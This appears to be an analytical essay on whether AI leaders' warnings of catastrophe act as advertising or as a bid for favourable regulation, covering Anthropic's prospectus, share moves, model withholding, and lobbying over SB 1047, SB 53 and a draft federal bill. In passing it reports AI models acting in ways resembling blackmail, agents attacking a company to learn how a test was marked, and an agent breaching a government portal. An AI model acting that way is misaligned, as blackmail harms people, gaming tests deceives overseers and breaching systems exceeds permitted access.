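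*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) applies this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Most hype is short-lived because people soon find out whether the product works. Insulin, for example, had one specific use, so its promoters would have struggled to recover if it had failed. AGI has no agreed definition, use or delivery date, so its promoters can change all three. The paper calls this "deep hype", a long-running promise to transform civilisation that is nearly impossible to check in the present. Warnings of catastrophe can sustain deep hype, as promises of abundance can, because both give investors and governments a reason to act now.

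Worldcoin, which Altman co-founded, comes close to being a product that fear of AI directly helps to sell. It offers people a digital identity and a financial network for a world full of AI. Altman is therefore selling a remedy for problems that his other company helps to cause, though these problems are far less serious than extinction.

The theory of deep hype plausibly explains how promises could work, but Belsunces Gonçalves supports it with the leaders' statements, not with measurements of how those statements affected investment. Some of the promises also have dates, such as DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg's 2011 estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, which is now close. And investors no longer have to rely on promises alone. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% from the previous quarter.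 An investor could want shares in a business growing at that rate without having any opinion about whether AI is dangerous.

### Criti-hype and wishful worries

Vinsel, who teaches at Virginia Tech, defined criti-hype as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He complained that critics of technology accept the promoters' picture of enormous change and merely replace the benefits with dangers. Vice's introduction to a podcast with him names social media and biogenetics as other technologies that attract criti-hype. For example, a social media company tells advertisers that it can steer what people buy, and a critic then warns that it can steer how they vote. If the company exaggerated its influence to win advertisers, the critic has repeated the exaggeration and given the company free advertising.

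The phrase "wishful worries" comes from the historian David Brock, who defined them as "problems that it would be nice to have" and contrasted them with the real agonies of the present. He used it in a 2019 essay about content moderators, who review what others post online and remove the worst of it. For example, a city council would have a wishful worry if it argued about parking for flying cars while its buses were breaking down.

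Both terms apply only if the technology can't do what people fear, so calling a warning criti-hype assumes that the technology can't do it. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarizes Vinsel's 2024 complaint that critical researchers prefer fashionable "emerging" technologies that hardly anyone uses yet to ones already doing harm. That complaint no longer fits AI, which programmers all over the world now use and which has broken into real companies.

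Critics of the AI leaders can also produce criti-hype. A trade union that warns its members that AI is about to eliminate half of entry-level office jobs is repeating Amodei's forecast, and an employer who reads the warning may decide to buy the software.

### Seymour's argument

Seymour's essay in Jacobin contains the fullest recent version of the claim that warnings raise money. It comes down to three steps:

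1. A machine that could end humanity must be immensely powerful.
2. An immensely powerful machine is worth an immense investment.
3. So when insiders warn that AI could end humanity, they attract investment to it.

Seymour doesn't think such a machine is coming. He argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, so his claim is about what people will conclude if they believe the warnings.

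The first step mostly holds for a superintelligence that outwits everybody, but a much weaker system could also do terrible damage if a government put it in charge of nuclear weapons. An audience may also take danger as a sign that a system is badly made. If a bank reads that hundreds of agents attacked another company to find out how a test was marked, it could decide that the agents are powerful, or that it doesn't want to give them access to its accounts.

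The second step is weaker, because investors pay for expected profits, not for power itself. Smallpox could kill a huge number of people, but owning a vial of it would not make anyone rich. To make money from a powerful AI, a company has to control it, be free to sell it, and survive lawsuits over the harm it does. A warning that AI may escape control casts doubt on all three.

However, extinction differs from other investment risks in a way that supports Seymour's argument. If AI kills everyone, an investor in an AI company ends up no worse off than his neighbour who kept her money in the bank. A selfish investor can therefore ignore the chance of extinction and consider only the futures in which he survives, where AI's power may make him rich. He can't ignore the chance of a lawsuit or a ban, because either would ruin him and leave his neighbour's savings untouched. By this reasoning, a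 warning of extinction should frighten investors less than a warning about hacking.

Whether warnings work as advertising depends on whether they raise investors' hopes about AI's power more than their fears of new rules and delays. A photo caption in Seymour's essay points out that the warnings haven't hurt business, which is true but doesn't show that they have helped. Money also poured into Nvidia and Meta, whose chief executives didn't join in the warnings. Nvidia is an especially awkward case for Seymour. It sells the chips that AI investors' money buys, so its chief executive, Huang, had good reason to spread fear if he thought it sold chips. Amodei repeated his call for a slowdown at a conference in San Francisco on 15 September, but Huang argued against slowing down, with the words "Run as fast as you can", according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to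 Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

### Recruits, customers and journalists

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, list several ways in which technology companies benefit from talk of existential risk, besides its appeal to investors. Such talk makes their products look sophisticated, makes jobs with them sound important, and draws attention away from legal trouble over copyright and surveillance. It may also help them get the rules they want. News organisations benefit too, since frightening stories attract readers and people tend to think pessimists are clever. Academics and campaigners who talk about extinction may therefore help the companies without meaning to.

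The list is useful, but it leaves out the drawbacks, and much of its support comes from other people's commentary. The effect on recruitment is the easiest to believe, since a researcher who fears AI might even accept lower pay at a company that promises to make it safe. But a company may also find it hard to keep frightened recruits quiet, as Anthropic did when Coxon resigned.

Talk of catastrophe is less likely to win over customers. A hospital that wants software to summarise patients' notes gains nothing from hearing that the software might resist being switched off. Caution has also cost Anthropic business. It refused to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026)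 reports that the company warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or abandon purchases. The refusal may also have won the company admirers, but it was unlikely to win business from the Pentagon.

### What Anthropic told investors

If danger is a selling point, it ought to appear in the documents companies write to sell shares. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before it first sells shares to the public. In it, the company warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and disclosed that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail. It also said that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe.

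Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's 335-page filing, compared with 38 out of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic's risk section runs to 69,800 words, more than four times as long as Meta's was. But length is a poor measure of how much a filing warns of catastrophe. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400 words, and many of Anthropic's pages are about ordinary business risks such as losing key staff or paying for more computing than it needs.

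The section is not good evidence of a sales strategy either. American law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks. Amodei's estimate of the chance of catastrophe was already public, and shareholders could have sued if the company had omitted that danger and something had then gone badly wrong. Lawyers would probably have insisted on the warning whatever its effect on buyers.

The letter to investors is more revealing, because the founders had more freedom over its contents. They wrote that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", which links power and danger much as Seymour says insiders do. They then presented Anthropic as a company founded to secure the benefits of AI and avoid the dangers. An investor could easily take this as a reason to buy.

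Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and takes the risk of extinction very seriously, read the prospectus closely and made the opposite complaint. He found only brief mentions of existential risk and thought Anthropic was playing down the danger to sound like a normal company. He read its main business plan as using AI to build better AI. Mills, by contrast, called the prospectus's risk disclosures the "wildest" in the history of share offerings. Both can be right, since the warnings are mild for Anthropic even though they are extreme for a prospectus.

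Mowshowitz's reading counts against the advertising theory. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it seems to have promoted its technology's power directly while emphasizing the danger less than its chief executive does in essays. A company that believed fear was the best way to attract buyers would have done the reverse. The sale went ahead on 19 November, more than three weeks after the prospectus came out, and Cameron reported that it broke the record for money raised. The warnings evidently didn't deter buyers, but those buyers could also read about the company's revenue in the prospectus, and nobody knows how much they would have paid without the warnings.

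### The share prices of September 2026

Amodei, Musk, Altman and Hassabis all called for slower development on Saturday 12 September, and investors could first respond on the Monday. The table takes its New York closing prices from The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026) and its New York morning prices from Roytburg's *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (2026). The Asian and European prices come from 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026), a Chinese report based on one by CNBC.

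| Company | Part in the AI business | Change on 14 September | Time of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Major investor in OpenAI | Down 10% | Trading in Japan |
| SK Hynix | Makes memory chips | Down more than 6% | Close in South Korea |
| ASML | Makes machines for chip factories | Down more than 4% | Morning in Europe |
| AMD | Designs AI chips | Down 4% | Close in New York |
| Nvidia | Designs AI chips | Down 3.3% | Close in New York |
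| Amazon | Runs data centers, part-owner of Anthropic | Down about 1.6% | Morning in New York |
| Meta | Develops AI, runs data centers | Up about 1.4% | Morning in New York |
| Microsoft | Runs data centers, investor in OpenAI | Up 1.6% | Morning in New York |
| Alphabet | Owns Google, part-owner of Anthropic | Up almost 2% | Morning in New York |

Among these shares, those of companies that supply equipment for data centers fell. A simple version of the advertising theory implies that all of the shares should have risen, because four of the best-informed people in the industry had just told the world how powerful AI was becoming. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, gave Roytburg an explanation unrelated to advertising. If progress slows, Microsoft and Google can stop building data centers and collect the income from the ones they have, which would help their cash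 flow but badly hurt anyone selling them chips.

But the falls don't refute Seymour. Investors heard a warning and a proposal to slow down at the same time, and the warning could have raised their opinion of AI while the proposal lowered their forecast of chip sales. Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies that critics most often accuse of advertising through fear, had no publicly traded shares that day. SoftBank's fall suggests that investors weren't enthusiastic about OpenAI's prospects, but SoftBank owns many other things.

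Roytburg notes other bad news: oil had climbed above $108 a barrel, the interest rate on ten-year American government debt had touched 5%, and traders expected the central bank to raise rates that week. Any of these can push down the price of technology shares, and a 3% fall in a day is not unusual for Nvidia. Luria also doubted that the slowdown was real, since no laboratory had announced that it would stop training models, and investors who agreed with him had little reason to sell.

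An experiment would be better evidence than one Monday's prices. Researchers could give professional investors the same description of an AI company, with a warning about extinction in half of the copies, and ask what they would pay for the shares. A third group could read about the AI's abilities with no mention of danger. If that group offered as much as the people who read the warning, investors would be responding to the claim of power, and the company could leave out the warning.

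### Industries that hid danger and industries that advertised it

Alexander objects to the advertising theory because companies don't normally boast that their products are deadly. In 1954 American cigarette makers published a statement in hundreds of newspapers telling smokers there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer. From the late 1970s Exxon's scientists privately forecast global warming accurately, but the company publicly emphasised doubt for years. Belsunces Gonçalves cites this history as a precedent for the way AI promoters use uncertainty. But the tobacco and oil companies used uncertainty to make their products look less dangerous, while AI leaders who warn of extinction make AI look more dangerous.

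Some companies do advertise danger, to buyers who expect to be safe from it or who enjoy the risk. Insecticide makers promise that their sprays kill, arms manufacturers publish the range of their missiles, and hot sauce companies put skulls on their bottles. But nobody sells an insecticide by warning that it may also kill the buyer's family. Extinction is a poor advertisement for the same reason, since the customer would die too.

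Smaller dangers make much better advertising. A bank that hears AI can break into banks has a good reason to buy AI that finds its security holes first. A government that hears AI could win a war has a good reason to get it before its enemies do. The advertising theory is therefore most convincing for threats that customers can buy protection from, especially when the company describing the threat also sells the protection.

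AI companies may also hide some dangers, as tobacco companies did, while advertising others. The Australian government did not learn that an OpenAI agent had breached its Medicare portal until about three months later. Whatever the reason for the delay, a company that wanted to use danger as advertising would probably have publicized the breach sooner.

### When a company withholds a model

The hardest case to judge is a company that announces it has built a model too dangerous to release. A careful company would do this, but so would one that wanted to publicize how good its model was. The facts in the table would help to tell them apart.

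| Fact to check | Points to caution | Points to marketing |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger | Outsiders can test the model or verify what it did | Outsiders have only the company's description |
| Access | Goes first to people who can repair the weaknesses | Goes first to the customers who pay most |
| Cost | The company gives up sales it could have made | The model is unfinished or too expensive to run |
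| Conditions for release | The company announces them early and keeps to them | The company drops them when a rival catches up |
| Publicity | The people at risk hear first | Journalists hear first |

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs. It published a small version but held back the largest one because it feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It then released bigger versions in stages, let university researchers study the risks, and published the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Although these steps looked cautious, OpenAI had briefed journalists before the announcement, and they produced headlines about a machine too dangerous to release. OpenAI also had no product to sell, so it lost no sales by withholding the model. In July Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company.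 In August two recent Brown University graduates released their own copy of the full model, made with about $50,000 worth of computing, which showed that others with a modest budget could build what OpenAI was withholding.

The harm OpenAI feared from GPT-2 didn't appear on any significant scale in 2019. That could mean the company exaggerated, or that the slow release gave people time to prepare. The lack of harm is weak evidence that the warning was marketing, because a sensible precaution often looks unnecessary afterwards.

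Anthropic had better evidence for its decision in April 2026 to keep Claude Mythos Preview from general release. The company said the model was extremely good at finding security flaws. One flaw it found had been in OpenBSD, a widely respected operating system, for 27 years, and programmers could examine both the flaw and its repair. Anthropic gave access to organisations that could fix weaknesses in important software, including the Linux Foundation, Apple, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. A cautious company would do this, but some of those organisations are also very rich potential customers, and two of them own large stakes in Anthropic.

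The cost to Anthropic is harder to establish. Limiting access to a popular model means giving up a great deal of money if a company has enough computers to serve everyone, but much less if it is short of them. Mills notes that Anthropic admitted in its prospectus to underestimating how much computing it would need. An outsider would have to know how many customers the company could have served that April to tell how much money it gave up.

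## Whether the warnings are a bid for favourable rules

Warnings about AI have already influenced legislation. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to back a federal AI bill that would override state laws. Lori Trahan eventually joined him, and wrote that the announcement of Claude Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her. So an alarming announcement by Anthropic helped a bill that would spare Anthropic and its rivals from obeying a different law in each state. Anthropic may not have intended this, but the effect helps explain why critics ask what AI leaders want from lawmakers as well as from customers.

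Critics disagree about which rules the leaders want. Some think they want strict rules, which would ruin smaller rivals. Others think they want weak rules or none, and talk about danger to look responsible. Either would be regulatory capture, since the regulated companies would shape the rules for their own benefit. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss, a historian of economic policy, call capture that weakens rules "corrosive capture".

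### How a rule can protect the companies it binds

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Regulation can do this by imposing fixed costs, which are the same for a small company as for a large one.

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to spend $10 million a year on tests, audits and lawyers. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, and 20% for one that takes in $50 million. If the small company was making a profit of $7.5 million, it now loses $2.5 million a year and must raise its prices, find patient investors or close. If it closes, the large company could take over its customers and may even gain from the law. If the large company keeps 20 cents of every extra dollar of sales as profit, $50 million in new sales would cover the law's full cost.

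A fee proportional to revenue would not have this effect, nor would a law that applied only to companies above a certain size. Anyone who suspects capture therefore has to check which companies a proposal would bind and how it would divide the costs among them.

In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained why people who gain nothing from such laws support them. Baptists campaign for a ban on Sunday alcohol sales because they think Sunday drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, like the ban because it closes the legal shops for a day. A politician can take the bootleggers' money and repeat the Baptists' arguments. The two groups don't have to conspire or even meet, and the Baptists are sincere.

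Evidence that AI leaders believe their warnings doesn't rebut the charge of regulatory capture. In Yandle's theory, "Baptists" support a rule out of sincere conviction and "bootleggers" support it because they profit from it, but one person can have both motives. Amodei, for example, may sincerely fear AI and still own about $20 billion of shares whose value depends on the rules.

### The charge that leaders want strict rules

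Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied Yandle's terms to AI in a June 2023 essay, "Why AI Will Save the World". In his version, the Baptists were people who truly feared AI, and the bootleggers were chief executives who wanted "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from competition by start-ups and by open-source developers, who let anyone download and alter their software. That October, Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team, told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open source.

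The second Trump administration took up the argument. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance said that when a massive incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. That October, Sacks, then the administration's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder.

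Some people who want strict regulation share the suspicion. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) called President Trump a fool for saying no regulation was needed, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution.

#### What Amodei proposed

Amodei has made three sets of proposals in 2026. In June Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety tests and to let the government block or delay dangerous models. The rules would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control and the use of AI to speed up AI research. Quartz (2026) reports that they would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and only if the developer either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

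His September essay, which Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed, proposed three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with nearly as much access as employees. Second, democratic governments and the industry would jointly control the pace of development. Third, the United States would seek a safety agreement with China while continuing to restrict exports of advanced chips. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

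On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and government control over the pace of the most advanced work. Under the speed limit, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026) add in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that he suggested letting the government block training as well as releases. He opposes a complete pause because he thinks it is infeasible and fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

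#### What Sacks answered

Sacks called the November plan obvious regulatory capture. He wrote that its requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he also complained that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations is about 100 times below what the leading models need.

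He is right that the number is low. Training on that scale takes about 7 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which came out in 2022, if they run at 40% of their top speed. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $14 million, which many start-ups can raise. The European Union uses the same figure in its AI Act, but California's main law on advanced AI starts at ten times as many operations.

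The June proposal, however, had a second test that would resolve much of the complaint. The company with $50 million in revenue from the example above would have no obligations unless it spent more than $1 billion on research. Sacks's small custom models are therefore safe unless the eventual law keeps only the first test, in which case his objection is serious and would become more so as computing gets cheaper. He seemed to accept this in October, when he wrote of an earlier Anthropic draft that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). He and Amodei therefore disagree less about small companies than his language suggests, and a few lines in the law might settle the disagreement.

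The speed limit fits the capture theory badly because a wait of 60 to 90 days, unlike a fixed cost, most burdens the companies moving fastest, including Anthropic. A suspicious reader could answer that if every large developer waits equally long, the leader keeps its lead and spends less on defending it. The restrictions on chip exports are easier to explain by self-interest, since they hold back Chinese companies whose cheap models compete with Claude, although Amodei also has a security argument for them.

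In September Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to prove their motives by slowing down without a law. Amodei now says Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule. Parekh (2026), in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, reports that the company also observes a 14-day version of the speed limit. These are small steps compared with the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants from everyone. They still count in Anthropic's favour by Sacks's own test, but he repeated the charge anyway.

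Sacks would rather rely on product liability, according to Constantin (2026), *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. A developer would need no permission to release a model, but anyone the model harmed could sue. This puts no fixed cost on a start-up that harms nobody. It would work well for damage of the size that courts usually deal with, but badly for a catastrophe. Nobody could sue if everyone were dead. Even if there were survivors, a company can't pay out more than it is worth and, as Anthropic warned its investors, insurers might be unable to cover the rest.

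### The charge that leaders want weak rules

In August 2026 Geoff Mulgan, a professor at University College London who once ran policy for the British prime minister Tony Blair, accused technology companies of talking endlessly about risk while stopping anyone from acting on it. *The AI distraction machine* (Mulgan, 2026) starts from a contradiction. To raise money, AI leaders have to say that AI will transform the world, but if it will, nobody should want private companies to control it. Mulgan lists seven moves he thinks they use to escape this conclusion.

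| Move | What the companies do, according to Mulgan | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Distract | Support interesting projects that have little effect | University centres on ethics, never on governance |
| Amplify | Issue vague statements about the end of humanity | The open letter from a 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico |
| Mystify | Describe AI as a kind of magic | Altman's phrase "magic intelligence in the sky" |
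| Feint | Call for regulation in public and lobby against it in private | Support for a universal basic income that they expect never to happen |
| Co-opt | Get their own people into key places and keep critics out | Britain's former science and technology department |
| Threaten | Warn governments that investment will go elsewhere | The warning that a strict country will fall behind |
| Block | Prevent the creation of institutions that could challenge them | A preference for summits and expert panels |

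In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026), an academic paper about public hostility to AI, Luccioni and LaCroix argue that executives spread alarm partly to gain authority over regulation. They point out that the same executives ask for cheap energy and looser environmental rules so they can build faster than China. On this view, the favours that matter most to the companies may come from laws that don't mention AI safety.

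Mulgan's list is a good guide to where to look, but he writes as if every company followed the same strategy. Zuckerberg, one of the leaders he names, rarely warns of extinction and lobbied openly against several AI laws, so the charge of a feint doesn't fit him. Some of the moves also look the same as innocent behaviour. A company that pays for an ethics centre might be distracting the public or might want advice on ethics. Musk gave $10 million for safety research soon after the Puerto Rico meeting, although Mulgan says that nobody acted on the sentiments expressed there. The money produced research but no rules, and the lack of rules was Mulgan's main concern.

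Feinting and blocking are easier to check, because companies leave records of the laws they support and oppose.

### What the companies did about actual laws

#### Europe

In May 2023 Altman asked the United States Senate to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems. A month later Time published a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in 2022, when they were drafting the AI Act. OpenAI argued in the paper that its general-purpose model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system and so should not fall into a category that carries heavy duties. The final law largely gave OpenAI what it had asked for, but put separate duties on the makers of the most powerful models.

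The paper is weaker evidence of insincerity than Time's readers might have thought. OpenAI wrote it before ChatGPT came out, and a company can reasonably argue that a chatbot that writes birthday poems needs less supervision than one that sorts job applications. But Altman did not mention the paper while he toured the world calling for regulation.

In 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code that companies could sign to show they were obeying the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused and said that Europe was heading down the wrong path. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

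#### California

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required AI developers to write safety plans and be able to shut down their models, and would have let the state's attorney general sue them over catastrophes. It applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it could hardly have driven small rivals out of business. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments to remove some of the state's power to act before any harm occurred. After getting most of them, it wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill, even though it would have bound xAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

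OpenAI and Google rejected regulation when it was offered, which counts against the idea that the leaders' warnings were a bid for it. A believer in the first charge could reply that the companies rejected it because it would have bound them and spared their smaller rivals, so it would not have protected them from competition. That may be right, but it would mean the companies wanted rules that bound others, and there is little sign that they supported any law that start-ups would have had to obey.

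The next year Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder successor. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. OpenAI, Google and Meta did not endorse it. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and two weeks later Sacks blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy".

#### Washington

A single national law is simpler for a company to obey than fifty state laws. Companies can also gain from a weak federal law that pre-empts the states, because it removes stronger state laws. In the spring of 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, without replacing them with federal rules. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google and Meta, among others, were urging the Senate to accept the proposal. OpenAI had already asked the White House for relief from state laws.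 Altman had asked senators for a licensing agency in 2023, but in May 2025 he told them that requiring government approval before a company released a model would be "disastrous".

Amodei opposed the freeze. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he argued ten years was far too long for a technology changing this fast, and that the freeze could leave nobody in charge of it. He wanted a national standard for transparency instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze.

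| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | Ten-year freeze on state laws (2025) | European code (2025) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Favourable after amendments | Opposed | Signed | Endorsed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Had asked for relief from state laws | Signed | Did not endorse |
| Google | Opposed | Lobbied for it | Signed | Did not endorse |
| Meta | Opposed | Lobbied for it | Refused | Did not endorse |

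Mulgan's account describes OpenAI fairly well. Altman asked for a licensing agency in 2023, and his company then opposed or failed to support the proposed American laws. Meta, which did not issue such warnings, also opposed most of them. Anthropic's record looks different until October 2026.

OpenAI published a plan for a federal law in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the plan specified pre-emption, the overriding of state laws, in far more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors on which the rest of it depended. If Congress had passed the finished parts first, the state laws would have been overridden before their federal replacement was ready.

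Since then the leaders' public position has hardened. On the day Amodei published his November plan, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with developers proving their safeguards at each stage. Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control. But VandeHei and Allen point out that there were no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay. The companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September.

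### The bill Anthropic circulated in private

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. The company had been calling for strong regulation in public, but the draft was much weaker than what its leader had called for in his speeches. It is a rare case where an AI leader's public statements can be compared with what his lobbyists asked for.

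Under the draft bill described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would test the models, but the developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

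Hashim (2026) raised more objections in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Under the draft, the evaluators would certify themselves. To stop a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that it did not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

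The draft would also have pre-empted state laws on advanced AI in New York, Illinois and California, including SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier. Obernolte and Trahan's bill, the FRONTIER Act, would do the same. But Anthropic's draft went further and would have stopped state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so only Congress could have tightened the rules later. Calvin thought the draft would probably make dangerous models harder to stop than they are today.

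Anthropic's defence was that the draft put its June proposals into legal language and left out newer ideas. Anthony Cimino, who leads its dealings with the federal government, wrote that Amodei's September ideas were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* but is unpersuaded, arguing that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it would accept. Cimino also admitted that the wording on pre-emption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Hashim allows that some parts of the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act, including the rules on companies' security and on AI that automates research.

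Sacks and Calvin attacked the same draft for opposite reasons, and both could have been right. The most convenient law for a large developer would be cheap for it to obey, expensive for its rivals and hard for the government to use, and it would override stricter laws elsewhere. Anthropic's draft would have been hard to use and would have overridden state laws. Whether it would also have burdened small rivals depends on its size tests.

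The episode is the clearest evidence in the record that a company's commercial interests influenced its safety proposals, but it is also evidence against the idea that AI safety campaigners are a front for the companies. Yandle's "Baptists", the moral campaigners, seldom read the draft law written by the "bootleggers", the businesses that stand to profit. Here the campaigners read it within days, said it was a bad law, and got a promise of changes from the company, whose warnings they largely agree with. Amodei's November plan, which would let the government block training as well as releases, is much tougher than the October draft. A revised bill would show whether his lobbyists are asking for what he proposed.

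### Lobbying and campaign money

Mulgan reports that about 3,500 lobbyists work on AI in Washington, that Alphabet and Meta each employ nearly 90 federal lobbyists, and that the industry spent more than $40 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. He gives no sources for these figures. The totals also don't show what the lobbyists asked for, because they include lobbying both for and against strict laws.

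Campaign money is more informative, because donors choose sides. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, and its main donors include Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and Brockman's wife. It supports light national rules and opposes candidates who favour strict state ones. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored his state's law on advanced AI. By February 2026 Meta had committed about $65 million to its own super PACs. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

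At that early stage of the campaign, the money against strict rules was more than eight times Anthropic's. This does not fit well with the idea that the industry as a whole wants regulation to keep rivals out. Brockman's conduct supports Mulgan's charge, because he signed a memo in November calling for limits on superintelligence after helping to pay for a campaign against legislators who tried to impose limits. OpenAI itself did not give to the fund, and Brockman might say that he wants national limits and objects only to state ones. Anthropic's gift is consistent with what Amodei says in public, though it also helped to elect people who may write the rules for his company.

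Those who complain of capture also have a stake in the rules. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups that would rather not pay for audits. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, counts 12 industry executives or investors with significant AI holdings among the 13 members of the president's science council, which Sacks co-chairs. If capture means that regulated companies shape the rules, a council like this advising a president against regulation fits the definition at least as well as Amodei's essays do.

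### Good rules that help big companies

A law can enrich the company that asked for it and still be a good law. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, opposed limits on them for years. In 1986 it came out in support of an international agreement, partly because it expected to profit from selling substitutes. The agreement came the next year, and the ozone layer is recovering, so DuPont's expected profit would have been a poor reason to reject the limits.

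Fortune made a similar reply to Sacks in August, noting that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Few passengers would give up aircraft inspections to help new aircraft makers. Whether AI safety rules are worth the loss of competition depends on how dangerous the most powerful models are, so the capture argument alone can't settle the matter. A law that puts a few start-ups out of business may be justified if the danger is real, but otherwise it gives Anthropic and OpenAI an unearned advantage.

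Lawmakers can also write the rules so that companies gain less from capturing them. The simplest way is to exempt small companies, as SB 53 does by applying its heaviest duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million. This answers most of Sacks's objection. The more small developers a law exempts, the less it protects incumbents, but it may also miss more of the dangerous models. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest models, and he feared that smaller ones could be just as dangerous. Many safety advocates share that worry about models that anyone can download and alter.

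Testing is another safeguard, if the testers are independent of the developers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their investments, and the agencies gave top marks to many bad mortgages. Hashim quotes a lawyer, Charlie Bullock, who expects Anthropic's self-certified evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and a public agency could choose who tests whom.

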